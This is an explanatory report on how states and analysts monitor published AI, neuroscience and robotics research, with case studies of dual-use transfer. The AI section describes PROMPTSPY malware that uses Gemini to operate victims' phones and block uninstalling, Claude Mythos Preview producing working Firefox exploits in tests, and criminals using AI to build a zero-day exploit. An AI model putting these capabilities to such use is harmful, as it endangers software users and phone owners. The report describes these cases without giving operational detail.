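# Monitoring published AI, neuroscience and robotics research, and limiting its spread

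## What research monitoring is, and why published results are hard to control

Research monitoring is the systematic reading of other people's scientific work to learn from it and judge their progress. Governments, companies and independent analysts do it. Most of their material is public: papers, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), patents, program code, job adverts and procurement notices. The practice raises a policy problem in artificial intelligence (AI), neuroscience and robotics, because many results have military or harmful uses as well as peaceful ones, and anyone can read them. Some people therefore propose that researchers withhold part of their work.

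Intelligence agencies treat such reading as a form of open-source intelligence (OSINT). *The INT of First Resort* (2024), the open-source strategy of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines OSINT as intelligence that comes exclusively from publicly or commercially available information and addresses a specific intelligence priority, requirement or gap. Under this definition, an analyst who reads preprints to answer a minister's question about a foreign drone programme is producing OSINT, unless she also draws on an intercepted email. A physicist who browses the same preprints out of personal interest is not, because the reading addresses no intelligence need.

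Science and technology intelligence is defined by its subject, so it can draw on secret sources as well as published ones. Holmes and Greenlee (2018), in *An Inflection Point for Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, contrast two views of its scope. US military doctrine concentrates on foreign developments with warfare potential, above all in weapon systems. The Scientific Intelligence Committee, an American interagency body dating from 1949, took a much broader view, covering "scientific potential, activity, and intent". R. V. Jones, who did this work for the British government, spoke of a "constant vigil" for new military applications of science. An analyst who follows the committee's view starts with the preprint, possibly years before the method turns up in a weapon, while one who follows military doctrine can wait until it does.

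States monitor foreign research because so much of the world's research is now done outside any one country. The United States funds about 25 percent of global research and development, Europe 20 percent and Asia 42 percent, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging the Global S&T Community* (2022). CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, puts the American share in 1960 at more than two-thirds, and counts ten times as much scientific literature worldwide as in 1980. It says good monitoring can help a government decide where to put research money and where to withdraw it, choose partners, make forecasts and notice unwanted transfers of technology. CSET estimates that China employs more than 60,000 people on such work, and uses that figure to argue for a new American monitoring centre.

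"Dual-use" has two meanings that writers often confuse. Export-control lawyers usually mean that something has both civilian and military uses, while people who write about misuse usually mean that it can be used for both good and harm. These meanings differ because a military use can be harmless, such as scheduling an army's ambulances, and a civilian use can be harmful, such as cloning a pensioner's voice to commit fraud. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) say that AI is dual-use in both senses, for the same reason that human intelligence is. A program that looks for software flaws, for example, helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them.

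Much of the debate about holding results back concerns capabilities research, meaning research whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, rather than safer or better understood. It typically produces techniques or design know-how that materially improve AI systems in training, after training or when the finished model runs. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls these algorithmic insights. The boundary between capabilities research and other AI research is blurred. Brundage and colleagues thought that even foundational work on understanding and controlling AI was inherently dual-use.

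Publication norms, which are shared expectations without legal force, largely determine what researchers publish, when, and in how much detail. US export law mostly exempts research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The norm in AI has favoured openness. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) cites researchers' backlash against a closed-access journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and conferences that had begun to demand code and data.

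### From preprint to product

Diffusion is the spread of a result from those who first obtained it to others who can use it. It happens in stages, and an outsider learns different things at each. Suppose a university group trains a small neural network that can fly a quadcopter through an unfamiliar building with one cheap camera and no satellite navigation. Firefighters could use it to search a collapsed building, soldiers to scout a house, and an attacker to carry a bomb past guards.

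When the group posts a preprint, outsiders learn that the thing is possible, which is very useful to anyone who was wondering whether to try. They also learn roughly how the network works, how often it succeeded in the test buildings, and usually who worked with whom and who paid. They do not learn which approaches failed before this one, or how often the drone hit a wall in flights that were not filmed. Many of the settings are missing too. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked the text of 23 machine-learning papers from a leading 2024 conference against 8,921 requirements that experts had drawn up for reproducing them. The text fully specified 45.4 percent of the requirements, and only 37.3 percent of those that concerned writing the code. Missing hyperparameters, the settings that researchers fix before training, made up about a quarter of the gaps.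 Liu and colleagues want to replace the conventional paper with another format, so they had a reason to look for gaps, and they did not count details that appeared only in released code. But their result is consistent with Whittlestone and Ovadya's observation seven years earlier that laboratories often publish less than a straightforward replication would need.

When the group releases its code, many of those settings become visible. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) sorted papers from NeurIPS 2025, one of the largest AI conferences, by what material was available. Of 687 papers that their classifier, an AI agent, could fully verify, 33 percent came with code, data and weights (the trained parameters of the model). Another 44 percent lacked the weights, 13 percent lacked the code, and the rest had no experiment to reproduce or had inaccessible material. Humans audited only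 a smaller pool drawn from these. Even well-documented work tends to leave unclear how much computing the experiment took. Salunkhe and colleagues could take that figure directly from the paper for only 20 of the 100 papers in their final test set.

A second group, in another country, then rebuilds the drone's network and reports a similar success rate. Anyone watching the field can now be fairly confident that the result is real, and that the ability exists in at least two places. To get there the second group had to supply tacit knowledge, the practical skill that a reproduction needs and that the paper leaves out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, adapt a classification by Collins that has three parts:

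- Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they assume that readers know the earlier work. A newcomer can recover it from the cited papers and their code.
- Somatic knowledge comes from a practitioner's experience. In software, a newcomer recovers it by running the program, watching what goes wrong and trying again.
- Collective knowledge consists of the habits of a whole research community, such as the usual way to clean a dataset, and a newcomer can infer it only by comparing many implementations.

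Li and colleagues define this formally. They start with the paper alone, then add the cited papers with their code, then the feedback from running the reproduction, and finally the wider community's implementations with the feedback from running those. A decision counts as tacit knowledge if the reproducer cannot settle it from the paper alone but can settle it with all of these sources. Everything they call tacit is therefore recoverable by definition. That is reasonable for software but less so for the drone, where only one doctoral student may know how to mount the camera so that it does not shake.

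Groups seldom write up failed replications, and a company or military laboratory that succeeds in replicating a result has no duty to tell anyone. The absence of a published replication is therefore weak evidence that nobody has managed one.

The original group now uploads its trained network as open weights, which anyone may download. People can use it without training anything or understanding much about it. Testers can probe the network directly to find out, for example, what sort of lighting causes errors, but they still may not know what data the group trained it on. Nobody knows who has a copy. The group can take the page down, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

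Finally, a company sells a drone that uses the method. Outsiders can learn its price, buy one, and measure its range and failures. Meanwhile, the company's engineers have improved the method and published nothing, so publication can stop just as the technology comes into use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the word "observability" for how much outsiders can infer from a system's behaviour. An observer can partly infer a model's architecture from its outputs and response times, but a subtle training trick may leave no trace. Many real results also skip stages, and a firm may go from laboratory to product without a preprint.

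### What a reader cannot copy

In many industries, making a product is harder than learning the published idea behind it. The United Nations University (UNU) gives the example of cars, where the expertise sits in physical products, proprietary manufacturing methods and tightly managed supply chains, and where reverse engineering is slow, expensive and imperfect. Much of neuroscience and robotics has similar protection, because someone who reads a paper on a brain implant still needs the implant and a surgeon to put it in.

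Published AI methods are hard to control because they are text, which can be copied for free. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2018 that attackers may find computers and drones costly to obtain, but that software and scientific findings are generally much easier to get, and that other groups reproduced many new algorithms within days or weeks. They concluded that limiting the spread of a given development would probably be difficult, even where it was desirable. Methods that a laboratory keeps secret can also leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation, and the size of an idea is a poor guide to its value. Experts at their workshop thought that an idea as compact as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

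Computing power does not leak that way. A training recipe is useful only to somebody with the computers, data and engineers to carry it out, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out. How much protection this gives depends on the result. The quadcopter's network is small and might need a few graphics cards, while a frontier language model needs a data centre. The protection also weakens over time, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of performance. According to the RAND study, this requirement halved about every eight months for language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, a rate that would cut it to an eighth in two years. The study's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with reportedly a tenth or less of the training compute and budget. But DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered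 only the final training run, not the earlier research, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

Skill used to be the other scarce input to research, and AI agents are starting to supply part of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which AI agents did all the engineering. They debugged the computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on logistics and on one bug in the software that ran them. Their judgment was weaker than their engineering. Human experts criticised the resulting papers for giving little justification for their training data and for arguing from examples.

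Salunkhe and colleagues measured how well AI agents do the narrower job of reproducing somebody else's result. The best agent at each level of access reproduced 41 percent of papers when it had code, data and weights, 27 percent without the weights, and 15 percent without the code. Withholding code therefore still slows such a reader down. The failures had little to do with computing power, since the average failed attempt used 29 percent of its allowance. Often the agent had written the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's figures. Each confirmed reproduction cost about $66, including failed attempts. The experiments were deliberately small, and each agent tried each paper at most once. They also excluded the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so a well-funded reader in late 2026 can probably do better than these rates.

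### Three readers of the same paper

Rivals monitor research to copy results, defenders to prepare for others using them, and overseers to find out whether something dangerous is near. A competing manufacturer reading the drone preprint would care most about the method section, and about the code and weights when they are released. A prison service that relies on jamming satellite navigation to keep drones out would learn that its jammers will not stop this one, and would want a working copy to test other defences. A regulator or an independent institute may not need the code, but would want the success rate, the change since last year, the computing required and the number of groups that can do the same. One organisation can have all of these purposes, as a defence ministry normally does.

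The central difficulty is that anyone can read a public paper, so its authors cannot choose whom it helps. Publishing helps the rival along with the prison service. Withholding the paper denies the rival the method, but the prison service also goes on buying jammers that do not work, and the regulator does not know that there is anything to regulate. These losses need not be equal, because a rich rival may rediscover the method or steal it, while a small oversight body can do neither. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights also confer an advantage for only weeks. Researchers use formal models of disclosure to try to determine whether publication helps attackers more than defenders on balance.

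The same conflict appears in the 2018 Montréal Declaration on responsible AI, which Whittlestone and Ovadya take as their starting point. Its principles call for restricting public dissemination when misuse is highly probable and would endanger public health or safety, but also for keeping AI research open and accessible to all. Whittlestone and Ovadya attribute the disagreement among researchers partly to values but mostly to beliefs about how likely misuse is, whether withholding research would prevent it or merely let another group publish first, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon enough to justify building the habit of withholding now.

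Whittlestone and Ovadya also break release down into content, timing and distribution, which makes the problem somewhat easier to manage. The drone group could publish its success rate but keep the weights, which would help the regulator more than the rival. It could also brief prison services some months before everyone else, much as computer-security researchers often warn a software maker before they announce a flaw. But somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and the groups left out may well be the poorer ones. Whittlestone and Ovadya worried that restriction would concentrate control over AI in a few wealthy laboratories and countries, and that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Outsiders have trouble checking for this because they can't tell whether a paper went unpublished out of caution, for commercial secrecy or because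 the experiment didn't work.

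## Case reports of dual-use results in AI, neuroscience and robotics

The drone group above is made up, but journalists, companies and analysts have traced some real results from a civilian laboratory to another use. A traced case can show which part of a result was reused, who reused it and what they had to add. These details differ a good deal between the fields. An AI method often needs no adaptation, while a finding about the brain may go through decades of other people's work before it is put to another use, and a robot design is of little use without a supply of motors.

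### AI: one skill for repair and attack

Many AI methods do not depend on what the data are about. A network that sorts photographs of crops can sort photographs of vehicles once it is trained on them. To change a language model's task, the user only has to type a different request.

According to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026), the Android malware PROMPTSPY sends the layout of a phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns the coordinates to tap and the gestures to make. An assistant that operates a phone for somebody who cannot use their hands could work the same way. PROMPTSPY also captures PINs and lock patterns, and it lays an invisible overlay on the uninstall button so that the owner's taps do nothing. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, described malware of this kind as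 mostly experimental so far.

The clearest case of 2026 concerns finding flaws in software. Defenders and attackers both read the code, guess where the programmer assumed something false, and build an input that makes the program misbehave. Their work differs only in the last step. A defender fixes the code and reruns the input to check the fix, while an attacker develops the input into an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get something the program should refuse.

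For a short time, AI models seemed much better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Early in the year Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that this was true of Opus 4.6, which had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A month later the company repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times. In 29 more attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, a step towards a working exploit. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had already repaired these flaws, so the experiment tested skill at exploiting known flaws and put no updated browser at risk. These are Anthropic's own figures, but the UK's AI Security Institute separately confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out network attacks in several stages without human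 help.

Mythos was also useful for repairing software. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws the model had found in Firefox, compared with 22 found by Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that such defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. However, SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* reports that Mozilla's official advisory credited Claude with only three of more than 40 CVEs, the numbered entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so many of the other flaws were probably minor. Mozilla also thought that an elite human researcher could have found every one of them. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations.

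By May 2026, Google's analysts had found that a criminal gang had used AI to write an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, in a popular open-source system administration tool. A developer had built an assumption of trust into the code that contradicted the tool's login rules, so an attacker with a valid password could skip the second authentication step. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls it the first confirmed case of its kind. The gang planned to attack many targets at once, but its own mistakes probably got in the way. Google warned the maker, which released a fix.

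The analysts recognised from the program's style that AI had helped write it. The code had a tidy, textbook layout, comments explaining each step, and a severity score that the model had apparently hallucinated. The evidence is persuasive for this exploit, but the method will mostly catch careless criminals, since anyone can delete comments. The analysts did not identify the model, although Help Net Security reports that they did not believe it was Gemini. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the gang used open weights or a commercial subscription, let alone which published research contributed to the exploit.

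Later reports describe more automated attacks. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that both criminals and APTs (persistent, usually state-backed hacking groups) were adopting generative AI in this way.

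A laboratory would have trouble publishing only the repairing half of this skill, because both halves start with a model that reads code well. The laboratory can limit who uses the model or train it to refuse some requests, but the research on how to build such models is already public.

### Neuroscience: three routes

Findings about the brain can inform the design of AI systems, and so contribute to any of AI's uses. The usual example is the convolutional network, a design for recognising images. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some cells responded to an edge at a particular angle in one small part of the visual field, and others to such an edge anywhere in a larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima imitated this arrangement in the neocognitron, a network alternating layers that detect features with layers that tolerate small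 shifts in position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a related network to read handwritten postcodes. Engineers have since used convolutional networks to read medical scans and to recognise military targets.

That route took roughly thirty years, and people added a great deal to the original findings. LeCun's group trained its network with backpropagation, a method of adjusting connections according to the network's errors, which owes little to Hubel and Wiesel's work on cats. An engineer might also have reached the same layout by reasoning that an object stays the same when it moves across a picture. Nobody in 1960 could reasonably have judged the cat recordings a weapons risk. Withholding them would also have held back medicine, because the same line of research changed how doctors treat squints and cataracts in children.

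Brain-computer interfaces are a much more direct route. These devices link the nervous system to a computer by reading signals from it or sending signals to it. To help a patient who cannot speak, surgeons may place electrodes on or in the brain. The patient tries to say known sentences while the device records, and engineers train a program called a decoder to match the recordings to the words. The decoder can then turn new brain activity into text. If the patient imagines movements instead of trying to speak, a similar procedure lets them control a cursor or a wheelchair, and in principle a drone.

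Armed forces are mostly interested in healthy users, and few doctors would agree to operate on them. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme called N3 to develop brain interfaces that need no surgery, for use by able-bodied service members. Signals are much weaker and more blurred outside the skull, so a decoder that works for a patient with an implant cannot simply be reused for a soldier in a sensor helmet, though the methods used to train it carry over better than its performance.

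The Chinese government supports brain-computer interfaces for civilian and military purposes. In *Brain-Computer Interface Systems, Qiyuan Lab, and the PRC's AI Push*, the China analyst Matthew Brazil describes a civilian device, the Beinao-1 implant, which can help people with aphasia (a loss of language) communicate. He writes mainly about Qiyuan Lab, an AI laboratory in Beijing. Its head, Liao Xiangke, is a machine-learning expert and a major general in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) who also oversees the Tianhe supercomputers at the National University of Defense Technology. The laboratory says on a recruitment site that it has 1,000 to 2,000 people.

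Brazil's evidence comes largely from that site. Between June 2022 and February 2025 Qiyuan advertised for neuroimaging specialists, for biology and computer-science PhDs with a neuroscience background, and for people to run biological experiments and process the data. By March 2025 it was also seeking a supervisor for an animal-testing facility and interns to work on brain-computer interfaces. Hardly any employees mention the laboratory on MaiMai, a Chinese professional networking site, and those who do are mostly former interns and human-resources staff. Brazil takes this to mean that some of the work may be sensitive.

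The adverts are good evidence that Qiyuan is building up its neuroscience, since one seeks a supervisor for an animal facility. They are much weaker evidence of what the neuroscience is for. None of the posts that Brazil describes mentions a device for soldiers, and in November 2024 Liao named large language models as the laboratory's primary focus. A laboratory working on medical implants, brain-inspired AI or a military interface would hire many of the same people. Brazil also does not trace the hiring to any published finding. He does show that Qiyuan reads about how its competitors are organised, because in 2021 it helped publish a comparison of American and Chinese research institutions. CSET has studied Chinese brain research by counting papers.

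The third route leads to chemical weapons. Anaesthetists need drugs that make people unconscious quickly, so pharmacologists publish how potent these drugs are and which receptors in the nervous system they act on. Someone who wants to incapacitate a crowd would look for similar properties. In October 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol containing fentanyl-type opioids into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants held more than 800 hostages. The siege ended, but well over 100 hostages died, nearly all of them from the chemical. An amount that puts one person to sleep can stop another's breathing. Anaesthetists manage this risk by watching one patient at a time, but nobody controls how much each person in a crowd inhales.

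The Chemical Weapons Convention allows some uses of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, so governments could argue that incapacitating agents were legal in police operations. In December 2021 the treaty's member states removed most of the basis for that argument. They voted 85 to 10 for a decision that using chemicals that act on the central nervous system in aerosol form is inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. The decision does not ban the chemicals themselves, their medical use, research on them, or publication of that research, and it does not address delivery by other means, such as a dart.

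### Mini Cheetah and the robot dogs

Robotics has the most thoroughly traced case of the three fields. Martina (2026), in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs*, reported that the Chinese company Unitree Robotics based its most successful four-legged robots on research funded by the US military. The documents support this claim fairly well, but they only partly support the stronger claim that published designs such as the Mini Cheetah from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave Unitree its start.

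Between 2010 and 2020 the US Army funded an alliance of universities, companies and government laboratories to work on robots. In 2016 members at the University of Pennsylvania removed the heavy central gearboxes from legged robots and put the motors in the legs. With little gearing, a push from the ground travels back to the motor, where the controller can measure it and adjust the next step. MIT's Biomimetic Robotics Lab built on this in Mini Cheetah, a 20-pound robot that could do a backflip. According to MIT News, its designer, Ben Katz, adapted its motors from small commercial ones for drones and model aircraft. *The Mini Cheetah Robot* (2019), a first-person account by its builder, dates the first version to March 2018. He then spent about a year revising the design and building ten more, some to lend to other research groups.

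Katz had described the robot's actuators, the units of motor and gears that move its joints, in his master's thesis. He told Martina that within six months he found Chinese copies for sale on the retail site AliExpress. In October 2019, Hackaday's *MIT Mini Cheetah Made and Improved in China* (2019) described one such seller, who claimed to have made the motors thinner and more resistant to dust. This is the best evidence of direct transfer in this case, because the thesis described a specific part and recognisable copies appeared soon afterwards. But neither account connects those sellers to Unitree.

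Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in 2016, about two years before Katz assembled the first Mini Cheetah. In his master's thesis that year, Wang cited MIT's earlier Cheetah robots, acknowledged the laboratory's "pioneering" contributions and referred to the Pennsylvania paper. He had therefore read the published work and used its principles before he had a product. He had other influences too, and called the founder of the American company Boston Dynamics his idol in IEEE Spectrum's *This Robotics Startup Wants to Be the Boston Dynamics of China*, which introduced Laikago, an early Unitree robot.

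The close resemblance came later, in Unitree's Go series. Katz told Martina that its dimensions were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's, "to the millimeter". Joao Ramos, who did research in the same laboratory at the time, said that Unitree had copied the shape, structure and design. Both men may be quick to see their laboratory's work in another robot, but neither seems to resent Unitree, and Ramos gave it full credit for the engineering that made mass production possible. Unitree claims on its website that it developed the motors, reducers, controllers and some of the sensors independently, which could be true even if it copied the body. Martina found nothing underhanded in this, because the Army programme had published its findings openly to stimulate the field.

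The papers alone do not explain Unitree's success, because an American company had the same knowledge and more. Gavin Kenneally worked on the Pennsylvania research and commercialised it through Ghost Robotics, so he had tacit knowledge as well as the published results. Ghost Robotics has shipped about 1,000 of its Vision 60 robots, which cost at least $165,000 each. Unitree sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025 alone, and its Go2 costs $1,600. The Vision 60 is a rugged machine for soldiers and hardly comparable to the Go2, but even Unitree's larger B series sells for under $100,000.

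### Parts, money and software in China's robot industry

Much of the difference comes from the supply of parts. *Embodied AI*, a study by MERICS, a German institute that specialises in China, describes how China's electric-car makers already had suppliers of batteries, sensors and other components that robots need. MERICS puts China's share of the key companies in the supply chain for humanoid parts at 63 percent, and estimates that hardware-focused firms such as Unitree can develop products at less than half the price of foreign competitors. Unitree's G1 humanoid costs about €11,650, compared with roughly €25,800 for Tesla's Optimus and at least €120,000 for Boston Dynamics' Atlas.

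Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, describe a state strategy in which Beijing sets the goal and provinces compete to reach it. The capital's own fund for AI and robotics is 100 billion renminbi, or about $14 billion, over fifteen years. They warn that provinces may duplicate each other's work and waste money, as they did with electric cars, though that competition also helped produce a world-leading industry.

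China's lead in humanoid robots is narrower than its production figures suggest. It made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, around 90 percent of the world's total, but the founder of UBTech, a leading maker, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. Robots in promotional videos usually follow a programme or a remote human operator. Three companies, Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan, supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise positioning. MERICS finds that most major Chinese robot makers work with products from Nvidia, the American chipmaker, in some way, and Unitree trains its robots' complex movements in Nvidia's simulation software.

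Published AI research reaches these machines much faster than mechanical skill does. Google DeepMind developed the first vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements, and Chinese teams are now building their own. DeepSeek released its R1 language model in January 2025. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe how, by March, UBTech humanoids running a model based on R1 were working as a team at a Zeekr factory, lifting boxes and assembling car parts. A company that buys its parts from the usual suppliers can therefore improve its robots within weeks by using another developer's language model.

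### Armed robots and the pledge of 2022

In October 2022, six companies promised not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that lets them move. The six were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree (Ventresca, 2022, *6 robot makers just promised not to weaponize their tech*). They also promised not to help others weaponize the robots, and to review carefully how customers intended to use them. The promise still allowed unarmed military work. Boston Dynamics had held a DARPA contract worth nearly $10 million, and its robots had been considered for rescue and logistics. Ghost Robotics, whose customers are mostly military and government bodies, was not among the six.

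Soldiers have armed Unitree's robots. In September 2023, US Marines attached a rocket launcher to a Go1 and fired it remotely in an exercise. That month, the US Army obtained a waiver to buy two Go2s on the grounds that American makers could not supply enough robots of satisfactory quality, though Martina could not establish whether the purchase went ahead. In May 2024, China's army took a robot dog with an assault rifle to a joint exercise with Cambodia. Euro2day's *Ρομποτικό σκύλο με όπλο δοκίμασε ο κινεζικός στρατός*, a Greek summary of a *Financial Times* report, identifies the machine as based on a Unitree model. Chinese state television has also shown a modified Unitree B1-series robot firing a rifle.

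None of these cases proves that Unitree broke its promise. The company says its robots are for civilian use, and in each case a buyer could have added the weapon without Unitree's help. But the pledge depended on sellers knowing their customers, which is hard when a robot costs $1,600 and reaches buyers through resellers. Governments have since applied stronger measures. The Pentagon put Unitree on a list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and in July the US communications regulator banned imports of future foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots. China will require export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026 because it considers them dual-use, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology*.

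Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. For Reuters' *From dance floor to war*, journalists reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, patents, academic studies and other records, the kind of open-source analysis an intelligence agency might do. In May 2025 the PLA invited bids for a humanoid, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label the camera, radar and motion data that humanoids learn from. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology modelled six robots clearing a building alongside soldiers, using equipment they expected to be available within five to ten years. The journalists found no armed humanoid in any operational Chinese unit and could not determine whether anyone had filled the orders for robots. The tenders therefore show only that the PLA wants humanoids. Other armies want them too, and the US Army has launched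 a competition for militarised humanoids with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts.

On the battlefield, drones matter far more than legged robots. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, semi-autonomous drones use AI to navigate and find targets, while ground robots carry supplies and retrieve casualties. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer report that the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese army's newspaper, predicts that robots able to perceive and decide for themselves will better withstand electronic jamming.

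### What else a copier needs

| Result | What publication supplies | What the copier still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| AI that finds software flaws | Training methods, sometimes open weights | Computing power and data to build a model, or only access to an existing one |
| Brain findings that inform AI | A design principle | Years of engineering, then computing power |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Decoding methods and electrode designs | Surgeons, consenting patients, laboratory animals and specialised hardware |
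| Drugs that act on the nervous system | Targets in the brain and relative potency | Skilled chemists, and a way to control the dose in a crowd |
| Legged robots | Body layout and actuator design | Motors, gears, magnets, batteries and a factory that can make them cheaply |

These needs affect how fast a result spreads and how easily outsiders can notice. A criminal with access to a suitable model needs little else, and may leave no sign until the attack. A brain-implant programme has to recruit surgeons and animal keepers, usually in public, which is how Qiyuan came to Brazil's attention. A robot maker needs suppliers and sells its finished products. Copiers can therefore move fastest in AI and leave the fewest physical traces there, at least when they use an existing model instead of training a large one.

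Withholding a paper does most to slow down people trying to copy the work when the paper is the hardest thing for them to get. For legged robots, the paper was probably one of the easier things to get. None of the American robotics researchers Martina interviewed wanted to keep such work secret, and they asked for help getting products to market faster. Researchers have an obvious interest in being free to publish, but the sales of Ghost Robotics and Unitree support their view.

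### Frequency and cause

Case reports do not show how often such transfers happen. Martina started from a successful company and worked back to its sources, as most reporters would, so theses that no manufacturer copied go unreported. To estimate a rate, somebody would have to start from the publications, for example by listing everything that the Army's robotics alliance published in its ten years, following each item forward and counting how many were used in a foreign product or a weapon. That count would still be too low, because armies and criminals do not disclose what research they have used.

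Showing that publication caused a transfer is just as hard. Wang's citations show that he read the American work, but he might have built a similar robot without it. Videos of Boston Dynamics' machines had already shown him that agile legged robots were possible, and anyone who bought a copied actuator could take it apart and measure it. Unitree's best-selling line does resemble MIT's openly described Mini Cheetah rather than Boston Dynamics' Spot, which used different technology, and this is some evidence that publication mattered. But Mini Cheetah also used small motors adapted from cheap commercial ones, so a company that wanted to sell robot dogs for $1,600 would have had good reason to prefer its design even if Spot's had been equally well documented.

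The copied actuators have the clearest link to a publication, because there is a dated thesis and a matching product. Katz had decided not to manufacture the actuator because he thought it had no market. He now believes robotics has advanced a lot because anyone can buy one.

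## Official documents on how states monitor foreign research

Martina worked backwards from Unitree's robots to the research behind them. Official documents allow the opposite approach, starting from how states collect research. A government that pays thousands of people to read foreign research has to write down what they should collect, for whom and with what money, and some of that paperwork becomes public. It is good evidence of what officials intended and how they organised the work, but it seldom records how engineers used the translated reports.

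### China's network of readers

China has left a particularly full record. In August 1956 its cabinet, the State Council, issued a twelve-year plan for science and technology (S&T). Article 57 gave "S&T intelligence work" the task of reporting new results at home and abroad, so that Chinese institutions could absorb them and avoid repeating them. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened an information institute that year, and in 1958 it became the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China (ISTIC), the central body of the S&T intelligence network. William Hannas, James Mulvenon and Anna Puglisi reconstruct this history from Chinese accounts in *China's Use of Open Sources*, a chapter of a 2013 book.

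In a 2021 report, CSET dates the system's statutes to 1958, when delegates to a national meeting produced five documents: instructions for strengthening the work, a list of principles and techniques, a proposed national network, secrecy rules and training requirements. People who read published journals still need secrecy rules because a list of what a weapons designer has asked for reveals what he is trying to build.

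By 1966 the network offered users 11,000 foreign periodicals, half a million reports, proceedings and theses, and more than five million patents. It also had several hundred thousand samples of foreign products. The national meetings then stopped until 1975, and Chinese specialists lament how little they achieved during the Cultural Revolution. In January 1989 the State Science and Technology Commission complained that some regions still had too many documents and others too few, and that staff still did most of the storage and handling by hand. It named five national centres, for engineering, natural science, military technology, patents and standards. In 2000 the State Council linked ISTIC and other technical libraries in a "virtual" national library, which has no holdings of its own.

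### One word for information and intelligence

The Chinese word for this work is *qingbao*, which can mean information or intelligence. CSET suggests that this may explain why Chinese officials take open sources more seriously than American officials do. If the language doesn't separate the two ideas, a journal article can count as intelligence without being secret. In the English translation of the Chinese textbook *Sources and Techniques of Obtaining National Defense Science and Technology Intelligence* (Huo and Wang, 1991), the editor also calls the distinction a Western one.

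Huo Zhongwen and Wang Zongxiao, however, base their book on the thesis that "information is not intelligence". They worked at the China Defense Science and Technology Information Center, ISTIC's military counterpart. The book's opening chapter, *A Summary of Collection Work*, defines intelligence as the knowledge somebody needs to solve a specific problem, and information as the raw material it comes from. Chinese has another word, *ziliao*, for the raw material. ODNI's definition of intelligence also depends on a particular need. Vocabulary therefore probably explains less of the difference between the two countries than CSET suggests.

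### From a request to an answer

Suppose that in 1990 an engineer at a Chinese missile institute wanted to know how American companies protected a nose cone from heat. Under Huo and Wang's scheme, a collector would first have to find out what the engineer really needed, and would also tell him what he could realistically hope to find. Huo and Wang complain that hardly any customers can state their needs accurately, and that military customers are sometimes unwilling to.

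She would then go straight to the source that held the answer if she knew which one it was, or scan several likely ones if she didn't. If she expected the answer to appear later, she would watch the channel where it would probably come out. Huo and Wang recommend reports on research funded by the US Defense Department, NASA reports and congressional publications on weapons programmes. An openly published document from Congress took about a year to arrive through the state import company, two to three months through an institution with an overseas office, and two to three weeks through a document company's express service.

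Huo and Wang also value conversation, because a scientist at a conference may describe an experiment two years before the written account appears, and can answer questions about it. ODNI's definition of open-source intelligence would exclude some of what Huo and Wang recommend, because a private talk between colleagues is not publicly available.

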